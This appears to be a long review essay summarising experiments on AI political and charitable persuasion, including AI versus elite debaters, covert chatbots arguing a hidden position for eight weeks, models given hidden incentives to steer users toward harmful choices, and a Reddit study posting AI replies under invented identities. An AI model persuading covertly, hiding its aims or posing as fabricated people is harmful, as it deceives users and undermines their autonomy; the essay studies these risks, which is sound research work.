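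An American study gives a cleaner test, because it compared tailored and untailored messages that people could not reply to. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 people on political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, or for a set position if they were neutral. Participants received one of four treatments:

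- a single general message
- a single message tailored to their background, including their age, religion, income, job and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model introduced no new arguments and used questions to help people persuade themselves

Two control groups read a message or had a conversation about board games.

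Argyle and colleagues expected each treatment listed to work better than the one before it. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an influential theory, people who think hard about an argument can change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. If so, an interview that leads people to produce their own reasons should be especially effective. But the interview was the weakest treatment overall and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The other three treatments moved opinions by similar amounts, and the significant effects in the two experiments were about 2.5 to 4 points.

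To check whether the treatments differed in their arguments as well as their presentation, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the main argument each person received. The summaries were very similar across the four treatments, so tailoring the message or turning it into a conversation seems to have added little to the same basic arguments.

This agrees with the British result on personal data. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have missed a benefit of 0.4 points but should have noticed a large one. The motivational interview also resembles deep canvassing, which did poorly in the British experiments. In both, the model encourages people to talk instead of giving them new information.

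The two studies may not conflict, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations far more persuasive than static messages and the American study did not. If conversation increases an effect of about 3 points by 40% or 50%, it adds only 1.2 to 1.5 points, which the American study could easily have missed. The British conversations may also have contained more evidence than the messages, whereas the American treatments made much the same arguments. If people are persuaded mostly by new information, a conversation should help mainly when it gives them more of it.

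Some researchers still think that tailoring is very powerful. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a consensus on its "decisive role" and cites an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, a result from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. That would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to about 64%. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes that experiment as comparing GPT-4, given demographic information, with human debaters. The figure therefore includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people, so it can't show how much the information added.

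A better reason for caution is that these experiments used fairly basic data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes conflicting findings on tailoring and cites the view that it needs richer psychological information, such as personality traits or moral values. *Sensed but Not Told* cites some evidence that messages matched to personality or values can be more persuasive than general ones. Commercial chatbots now store memories of earlier conversations, which may include worries and private problems that a list of demographics would miss. Neither of the large studies tested a model that had months of earlier conversations with a participant to draw on.

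Personal data could also help a campaign identify undecided voters, choose which issue to raise with each of them, or find a message that gets them to start talking. These experiments weren't designed to measure those benefits. The researchers chose the issue and paid people to take part.

For the kinds of personal data tested so far, the fear of microtargeting seems exaggerated. A chatbot that knew nothing about a person beforehand was about 95% as persuasive as one that had their data. The 0.4-point benefit of having the data could still matter in a close contest if a campaign reached millions of people, but privacy rules that kept such data from chatbots would do little to make them less persuasive. Anyone who could instruct a capable model to give people a lot of information would still have most of the persuasive power, whether or not the information was true.

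## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Most of the experiments so far compared a chatbot with a control conversation, a written message or another chatbot. They show that AI can change opinions, but not whether a skilled, well-prepared person could change them more. Earlier comparisons with people mostly used online survey workers with no particular training in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with much stronger human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers, in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

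### How the contest worked

Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or allowing more immigration. A web platform then randomly matched them with an AI or a human who argued for that position in a live text chat. The typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

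The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed all of them to provide information, which was the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments.

The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary survey workers, chosen to resemble the British population. They had no time to prepare, and only the top 10% earned a £10 bonus.

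The researchers first held a tournament to find naturally persuasive people. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 survey workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people, and those who changed their partners' opinions most went on to the next round. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to compete against the AI, and 87 took part.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had competed for about nine years on average. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They voted to argue the positions they expected to defend best, and the other human groups and the AI argued the same ones. The researchers paid the debaters for about eight hours of research.

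The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public over their careers.

Most of these people had a strong financial incentive to try. The best four in every group except the ordinary survey workers won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone who matched the AI would have earned £15 each time. The debaters averaged about £8.50 per conversation.

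| Persuaders | Base pay per hour | Notice and practice | Effect in points | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days, no practice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

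The AI was clearly more persuasive than every human group. Skill and preparation helped, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as the ordinary survey workers, but their effect was still only about two thirds of the AI's.

No individual persuader seems to have been more persuasive than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in their first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a debater who had received extra coaching, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Most persuaders had few conversations, so the statistical model pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average, which makes exceptional people look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. About 16 would be expected by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

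The AI also led on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who initially disagreed and among those who knew less about the issue. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with the AI, perhaps because human partners took longer to reply. The researchers recalculated the results under the assumption about these dropouts that was least favourable to the AI, and the AI was still more persuasive.

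### What the contest left out

The conditions favoured the AI in some ways. Everyone had to type, and people could not paste in prepared passages or start writing while waiting for a reply. The researchers banned pasting so that nobody could borrow arguments from another chatbot, but a campaign worker answering messages from voters could normally reuse a good paragraph.

Typing was probably the greatest handicap for the canvassers, who were used to meeting people in person. They did no better than the tournament winners, which suggests that much of what they had learned did not carry over to text or to arguing about government policy. A canvasser at the door can convey warmth, notice hesitation and show they care by turning up. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans might do better face to face, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them. But they also cite findings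 that video has been only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging, and that careful, nonjudgmental listening added nothing to persuasion in video calls.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the AI won these contests but doubts that it has reached the level of professionals in general. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, attracting attention and spreading new ideologies, a much wider set of abilities than a single conversation can test. By that standard, Linch places current AI somewhere between the typical person and the typical professional, mainly because AI persuasion has had little visible effect in the world. This could also mean that few people have used AI to persuade on a large scale, or that its users have struggled to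 get an audience.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The researchers next tried to close the gap from both sides. Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. They then argued the same positions again.

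After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 4.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation, up from about 3. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the estimated improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5). The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). Coaching may have helped modestly, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the additional practice the same debaters had gained by then.

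The researchers also limited the AI's throughput, meaning how much text it could produce in a given time. In the first experiment, the debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words and replied almost instantly. The constrained version aimed for 51 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before replying.

The delay was easy to impose, but models are poor at writing to an exact length. Some kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers corrected each model's target every day. If *E* is the length they wanted on average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the new target is

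(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose that *E* is 51 words and that a model has averaged 57 words halfway through the experiment. The target for the remaining conversations is then (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the model's average over the whole experiment to 51.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary version (2.8 to 5.5). Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the limits must have caused that loss.

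This is strong evidence that the AI won largely by writing more and faster. It does not show that the AI and the debaters are equally skilled when they write the same amount, because the debaters who tied with the AI had just had eight hours of coaching. Before coaching, they were 6.0 points behind the AI, and removing 4.2 points from that gap would leave the AI slightly ahead.

The test also can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the researchers limited both together. A long wait might lose someone's attention even if the reply is good, but participants didn't end their conversations with the slower AI early. Those conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary version and 4.7 for the coached debaters.

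The AI's advantage might shrink considerably in spoken conversation, though none of these experiments tested this. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at roughly 150. A well-informed person could therefore deliver several times as much information by speaking, and an AI would have to slow down to be understood.

### Facts, and whether people notice false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that models making more factual claims tended to persuade people more. The throughput test let them check this in a contest with humans. An automated system counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation for the ordinary AI and about 12 for the constrained version.

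Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers constrained the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by between 6 and 7 points, while the AI seemed more human. The ratings related to information fell most, but the less enjoyable conversation could also account for some of the lost persuasion.

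Across the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about as much extra persuasion as going from 20 to 40. It was equally strong among the four human conditions alone, but a line can easily fit four points well.

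Hackenburg and colleagues also compared humans and AI at the same number of claims and found only a small difference in persuasiveness, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that an AI's individual claims are not much more persuasive than a human's, and that AI is more persuasive mostly because it makes more claims.

The constrained AI fits this account poorly, because it made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. With that condition included, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims (−0.1 to 3.0). The debaters may have chosen better facts or explained more clearly why each one mattered, which a count of claims does not measure. As in the earlier British experiments, the link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation.

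This is harder than usual for outsiders to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not let the researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model. The team has published its measurements and 24 example conversations.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that fact-based persuasion is "good news for human reasonableness, not bad". He reasons that if a persuader needs evidence, reality limits what anyone can be persuaded to believe. An AI that gave people more facts could leave them better informed.

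Stafford's argument depends on people being able to tell real evidence from false evidence, and participants were very bad at this. The inaccuracy of a persuader's claims correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt the persuader had lied to them, so it explained about 0.25% of the variation in that feeling.

The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the automated fact-checker makes mistakes, which would weaken any correlation, and a person who spots an error may attribute it to carelessness rather than lying. But if participants had readily noticed false claims, their ratings should have clearly reflected it. Similarly, people who talked with the misleading model in the conspiracy experiments rated it about as unbiased as the truthful one.

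The need for evidence limits an honest persuader much more than a dishonest one. The effect on public knowledge depends on which model people use and what it replaces. Some models in these experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a lot of ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading, so an imperfect chatbot could still be an improvement.

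### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, more than two thirds of those in the three opinion experiments, rated the same positions again. A median of ten months had passed since the conversation for participants in the first two experiments, and five months for those in the canvasser experiment.

Most of the effect had disappeared by the follow-up. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversations to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5%. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and the people who did not return may have differed from those who did, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall decline.

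The drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 is much more likely to have happened because most of the change in opinion had disappeared, or had never been a change in opinion, than because people answered the later survey carelessly. Someone who picks numbers at random gives a rating unrelated to any earlier conversation, so the measured effect shrinks in proportion to how many people do this. For careless answers alone to explain the drop, about 85% of people would have had to answer at random at the follow-up and nobody in the original survey.

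That second possibility is a demand effect. Some participants may have raised their ratings just after the conversation to be polite, and months later they would have had little reason to do so again. Ratings would also fall if people had sincerely changed their minds but later forgot the arguments or heard the other side, so the decline fits either explanation.

The remaining 1.9 points are more informative. If they are not due to chance, they are hard to attribute to politeness, so the AI probably did change some opinions for months. Demand effects also do not easily explain why the AI beat humans. The AI and the humans argued openly for the same positions, and participants did not know which they were talking to, so both groups got much the same hint about the desired answer. Equal politeness in both groups would cancel out when the researchers subtracted one group's result from the other's.

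Based on the follow-up, an AI's advantage over a skilled human could matter for a few days or weeks before a vote, but one conversation with either was a weak way to permanently change what people think about the monarchy or immigration. The researchers suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by donations, which cost participants money, unlike a changed answer on a rating scale. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

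The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The typical conversation took ten minutes.

Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person (11.3 to 23.1) and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8), a difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). The AI's estimated effect was 2.7 times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain, and less reliable than the difference, because the canvassers' true effect could have been close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

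People who talked with the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to donate than those who talked with a canvasser. Among donors, those who talked with the AI gave about 13 pence more on average. This second comparison is weaker because it includes only people who chose to give, and the AI may have attracted different kinds of donors than the canvassers did.

Participants also rated the conversations on seven things that might encourage giving, such as stirring their emotions or helping them make a plan to act. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although the researchers had told it to pursue only one. It may have used the other techniques unprompted, or people who felt persuaded may have rated their partner higher on everything.

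Linch fairly objects that a decision about pennies may not generalize to ordinary donations. AppcoUK's own record works out at about £36 per donor, and its canvassers had to persuade people to give money they already regarded as theirs. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier. The canvassers may therefore have scored low because the task did not call for their main skills, such as winning the trust of someone about to hand over bank details.

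A median of four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice, and found no significant effect of the original conversation on how much they donated. The charity still kept the first donation. Someone who wants a gift, a signature or a purchase needs the effect to last only until the person acts, so its rapid decline protects people less against this kind of influence than against attempts to change their long-term views.

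### Does changing minds lead to action?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the conversations that change opinions most are also the ones that get people to act, which the donation experiment had not done. Their two petition experiments involved 14,779 British adults, who talked with a model for about seven minutes on one of ten causes, including nuclear disarmament, child poverty and pig welfare. The researchers told the models to get people to sign a petition without revealing this aim.

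The petitions were real. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, conversations raised the proportion of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points over a control conversation. People also donated 8 pence more of a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4. When they could later redirect money raised for the organisation to a different charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. To test whether they would do tedious work for the cause, the experiment also let them raise more money by clicking a button up to 100 times. They clicked only 2.3 more times than the control group, and this effect was no longer significant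 when the petition on child poverty was excluded. In the second experiment, in March 2026, conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points.

On average, talking with a persuasive model changed both attitudes and behaviour, but the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across the eight strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

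Similarly, how much people felt they had learned was strongly correlated with attitude change across conditions, at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, but its correlation with signing was slightly negative in both.

These correlations rest on very few data points. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the range is wider. The strategies in the second experiment also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The experiments give no reason to expect attitudes to predict behaviour, but a moderate link is still possible.

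The finding on information is more secure because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, and in both experiments providing facts about the issue was better at changing attitudes but no better at getting people to sign. One likely reason is that most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition and needed less convincing.

In the contest with the debaters, AI changed opinions more than expert humans did in text conversations, largely by supplying more information. But information seems to be the factor that matters least for getting people to sign. AI also beat professionals at prompting an action in the Save the Children experiment, though the researchers had given the model different instructions for that task. The persuaders who change opinions most may not be the best at getting people to vote, get vaccinated or make large donations, none of which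 these experiments measured.

### Getting people to listen

Participants in all these experiments were paid for their attention. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. A campaign's chatbot would have to compete with everything else on a person's phone before it could present any facts. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

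In the reply quoted by Techdirt, Stafford says that people can decide whether to open themselves to persuasion, and that few would choose to spend 14 minutes with a stranger who wants to change their mind. If persuasive text becomes common, Stafford adds, people may learn to ignore it.

Some evidence suggests that AI can persuade people who have not been paid to take part. Linch describes a covert test on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. Researchers in Zurich posted AI-written replies under false identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, and the accounts seem to have changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so they were unusually receptive, and the invented life stories may have given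 the replies an advantage that an honest chatbot would not have.

Getting people's attention is also less of an obstacle for a chatbot they already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to influence those users would not have to find them or persuade them to start a conversation.

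## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to argue for one side of a political question when users raise the subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a version of this in a preregistered field experiment, which studies people in conditions close to their ordinary lives. Kalla is a political scientist at Yale University who also worked on the comparison of chatbots with a persuasive video.

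The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the first group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

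The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.06 to 0.09 SD, depending on how much precision Kalla gained by adjusting for people's earlier views. With that margin, the true effect could also be around three times the estimate, but that would still be only about a third of the open conversation's effect.

The results of the open conversation also rule out two explanations for the small covert effect, that the participants were unusually stubborn and that people refuse to change their minds about this policy. Assignment was random, so the people who barely moved in eight weeks were much like those who moved a lot in one conversation. The 21-point effect is close to what Chen and colleagues found in 2026 when chatbots argued about tuition fees.

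### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot could argue only with people who brought up the policy. If the 0.034 SD effect is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, as is usual in such experiments, it includes people who never mentioned the policy and so never read an argument about it. In that case, it equals the share of people the chatbot argued with multiplied by the average effect on them.

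Suppose the policy came up in conversations with only 9% of participants, and the covert arguments moved those people by 0.36 SD, as much as an open conversation. The average effect would be 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. If the policy came up with half the participants, the effect on each of them would have been about 0.07 SD. If it came up with everyone, the covert arguments would have been about a tenth as effective as an open conversation.

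If few people raised the policy, a covert chatbot may be very persuasive when the policy comes up, and a company could have the chatbot raise it itself. If nearly everyone raised it, people can apparently use such a chatbot for two months without changing their views much.

Rare exposure seems a likelier explanation for the 0.034 SD figure than weak arguments, because most people probably don't often ask a chatbot about one particular economic policy. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even when AI use is widespread. But working out how much rare exposure and weak arguments each contributed would require data on how many participants raised the policy, how often they did so and how much the chatbot wrote in reply.

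Even with that count, comparing people who raised the policy with the whole control group would be misleading, because people who bring up economic policy probably care more about it. It would be fairer to compare them with control participants who also raised it. The covert instructions should not affect who raises the policy, since a person's first mention of it comes before the chatbot has argued about it.

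The amount of persuasive text may also have mattered. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot told to be concise wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but its effect did not clearly differ from the longer version's. But 588 words about someone's own belief is still much more than a sentence or two in an answer about something else, such as a household budget.

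Some of the covert effect may have faded before the experiment ended. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so if Kalla measured attitudes soon afterwards, its effect had little time to fade, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Fading at that rate could make the covert effect two or three times smaller, but could not explain a tenfold difference.

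Finally, the covert arguments may have been weaker, because a chatbot that has to seem like an ordinary assistant must answer the question it was asked and can't keep pressing its case. Hiding the aim should not in itself make a chatbot less persuasive, though. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment in which telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. In *Just the Facts*, a similar announcement made no detectable difference.

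Kalla could have separated these explanations by adding a fourth group, whose chatbot would bring up the policy unprompted without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Everyone in that group would have received the arguments, making their strength easier to judge.

### Hidden aims when the subject always comes up

Two smaller experiments hid the chatbot's aim but made sure everyone discussed the relevant subject. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 American and British adults chose an everyday question to ask GPT-4o, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then exchanged five to ten messages with the model and rated the belief again.

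The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. Depending on the condition, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as steering the person towards spending more, a hidden incentive meant to benefit the person, or no hidden incentive. The researchers also varied whether the model received a profile of the person. Participants knew the study's procedures and agreed to take part, but learned about the hidden incentives only in a debriefing at the end.

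Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, so a rise of 16 and a fall of 16 both count as 16. With direction included, the median change was close to zero, and the standard deviation was about 22 points. If the changes had followed a bell curve centered on zero with that spread, their average size would have been about 17.5 points. The 16-point figure is therefore compatible with the conversations having had no overall effect in either direction.

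The overall average is also compatible with real effects that cancelled out, for example if harmful and beneficial incentives pushed people in opposite directions. Only a comparison between the conditions can show how much the incentives mattered.

In the study, manipulative language poorly predicted how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers scored every conversation with prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, at just 0.14. A company that audited its chatbot only for manipulative wording could miss conversations that had changed people's beliefs.

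The researchers also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which an AI with a hidden objective moved people towards harmful choices in financial and emotional decisions. An AI given only the hidden objective was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological strategies. This is further evidence that covert persuasion can work when people are already discussing the relevant decision.

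### Moral judgments two weeks later

The second experiment had far fewer participants but followed them for longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants read descriptions of eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they had a five-minute conversation, speaking aloud to a chatbot that replied in text, and then rated the act again.

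The researchers told participants that the session would have eight rounds of interaction and a questionnaire, but did not tell them that the chatbot would try to change their judgments. In four rounds, it argued for a more lenient view if the person's rating was above 5 and a stricter one if below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs.

People's views moved in the direction the chatbot argued. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 among the 47 people who completed the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, although this result is based on only 26 people. Two weeks later, the averages had moved slightly further, to 6.81 and 4.67.

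Teng and colleagues describe this effect as strengthening over time, but neither of the later changes was statistically significant. The neutral rounds also give a reason to doubt it. In the leniency analysis, ratings fell by 0.17 points between the end of the session and the follow-up, but ratings for acts people had not discussed fell by the same amount. The difference between the two was therefore about 0.47 points both times, or about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. This is good evidence that the change lasted for two weeks, but it provides no evidence that the change grew.

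Regression to the mean could account for part of the initial change, because the chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. The neutral rounds included both high and low ratings, so their movements toward the mean could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

With only about 50 participants, only fairly large effects were likely to reach statistical significance, and significant estimates from samples this small tend to be too large. The participants were also young. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated as moderately wrong, so that ratings could move in either direction. The results are therefore weak evidence about deeply held moral convictions, such as a belief that torture is always wrong.

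Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot even when they notice it is arguing for a position. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

If the basic effect is real, it fits the idea that Kalla's covert chatbot had too few opportunities to persuade. Hiding the aim did not prevent persuasion in Hong Kong, where every persuasive conversation was entirely about the act that people had just judged. But the studies differ in too many other ways, including their topics and participants, for this comparison to settle the question.

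### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps. In John Zaller's 1992 account, a voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because researchers pay people to read the message.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In one experiment, 5,198 Americans talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. The conversation and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

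Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost a campaign to achieve that lasting 5-point effect outside a survey. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They compared these with recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and with an unskippable YouTube video advertisement.

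| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The last column is the cost of each conversation or view divided by the proportion of people it persuades. For Prolific, this is $2.39 divided by 0.05, or about $48.

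The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the effects Chen and colleagues assumed. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would carry over from a survey to YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. People who choose to type replies are probably more attentive than people waiting for an advertisement to end, so the chatbot's effect may need a smaller reduction, but it probably needs some.

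Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also found that Prolific users engaged with the chatbot more than people recruited through Meta, so it is risky to assume the same effect for both groups. The "persuaded voters" in these estimates are people who came to support a tuition policy in a survey, and they might not vote differently because of it.

The recruitment figures are more reliable, because the researchers observed them directly. The paid advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, if about 5% of those succeeded, 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500.

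Newer models have improved only the second step. In their 2026 experiments, Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by 20 points instead of 13. If the larger effect lasted as well as the smaller one, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, but the same number of people would answer the advertisement.

Kalla's field experiment shows that getting people to use a chatbot and getting its political message to them can be separate problems. Participants already had access to the covert chatbot for eight weeks, but it could deliver its message only when they talked about the policy, so they could use it without ever receiving that message.

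### Do laboratory studies overstate real influence?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because researchers can place every participant in an openly persuasive conversation, while a chatbot can't force its users into one. The 0.36 SD effect is therefore a poor estimate of what happens to a population that is free to avoid such conversations, even though it is a good estimate of what happens in them.

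*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. People who sign up for experiments agree to pay attention, may not hold their views strongly and tend to trust the AI by default. Tadepalli then looks for effects outside experiments and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races.

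This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI can't answer anyone's objections. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a persuasive effect of half a point. Tadepalli adds that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them gained much of an audience. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and the more successful ones may have been harder to catch.

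One campaign's results with AI text messages are more relevant. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

One reply to the claim that experiments overstate AI's influence is that people use chatbots for years, so small effects might add up. Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them. Kalla's experiment directly tested repeated use and found little sign of this, but eight weeks may be too short for that kind of trust to develop, and the chatbot never raised the policy itself.

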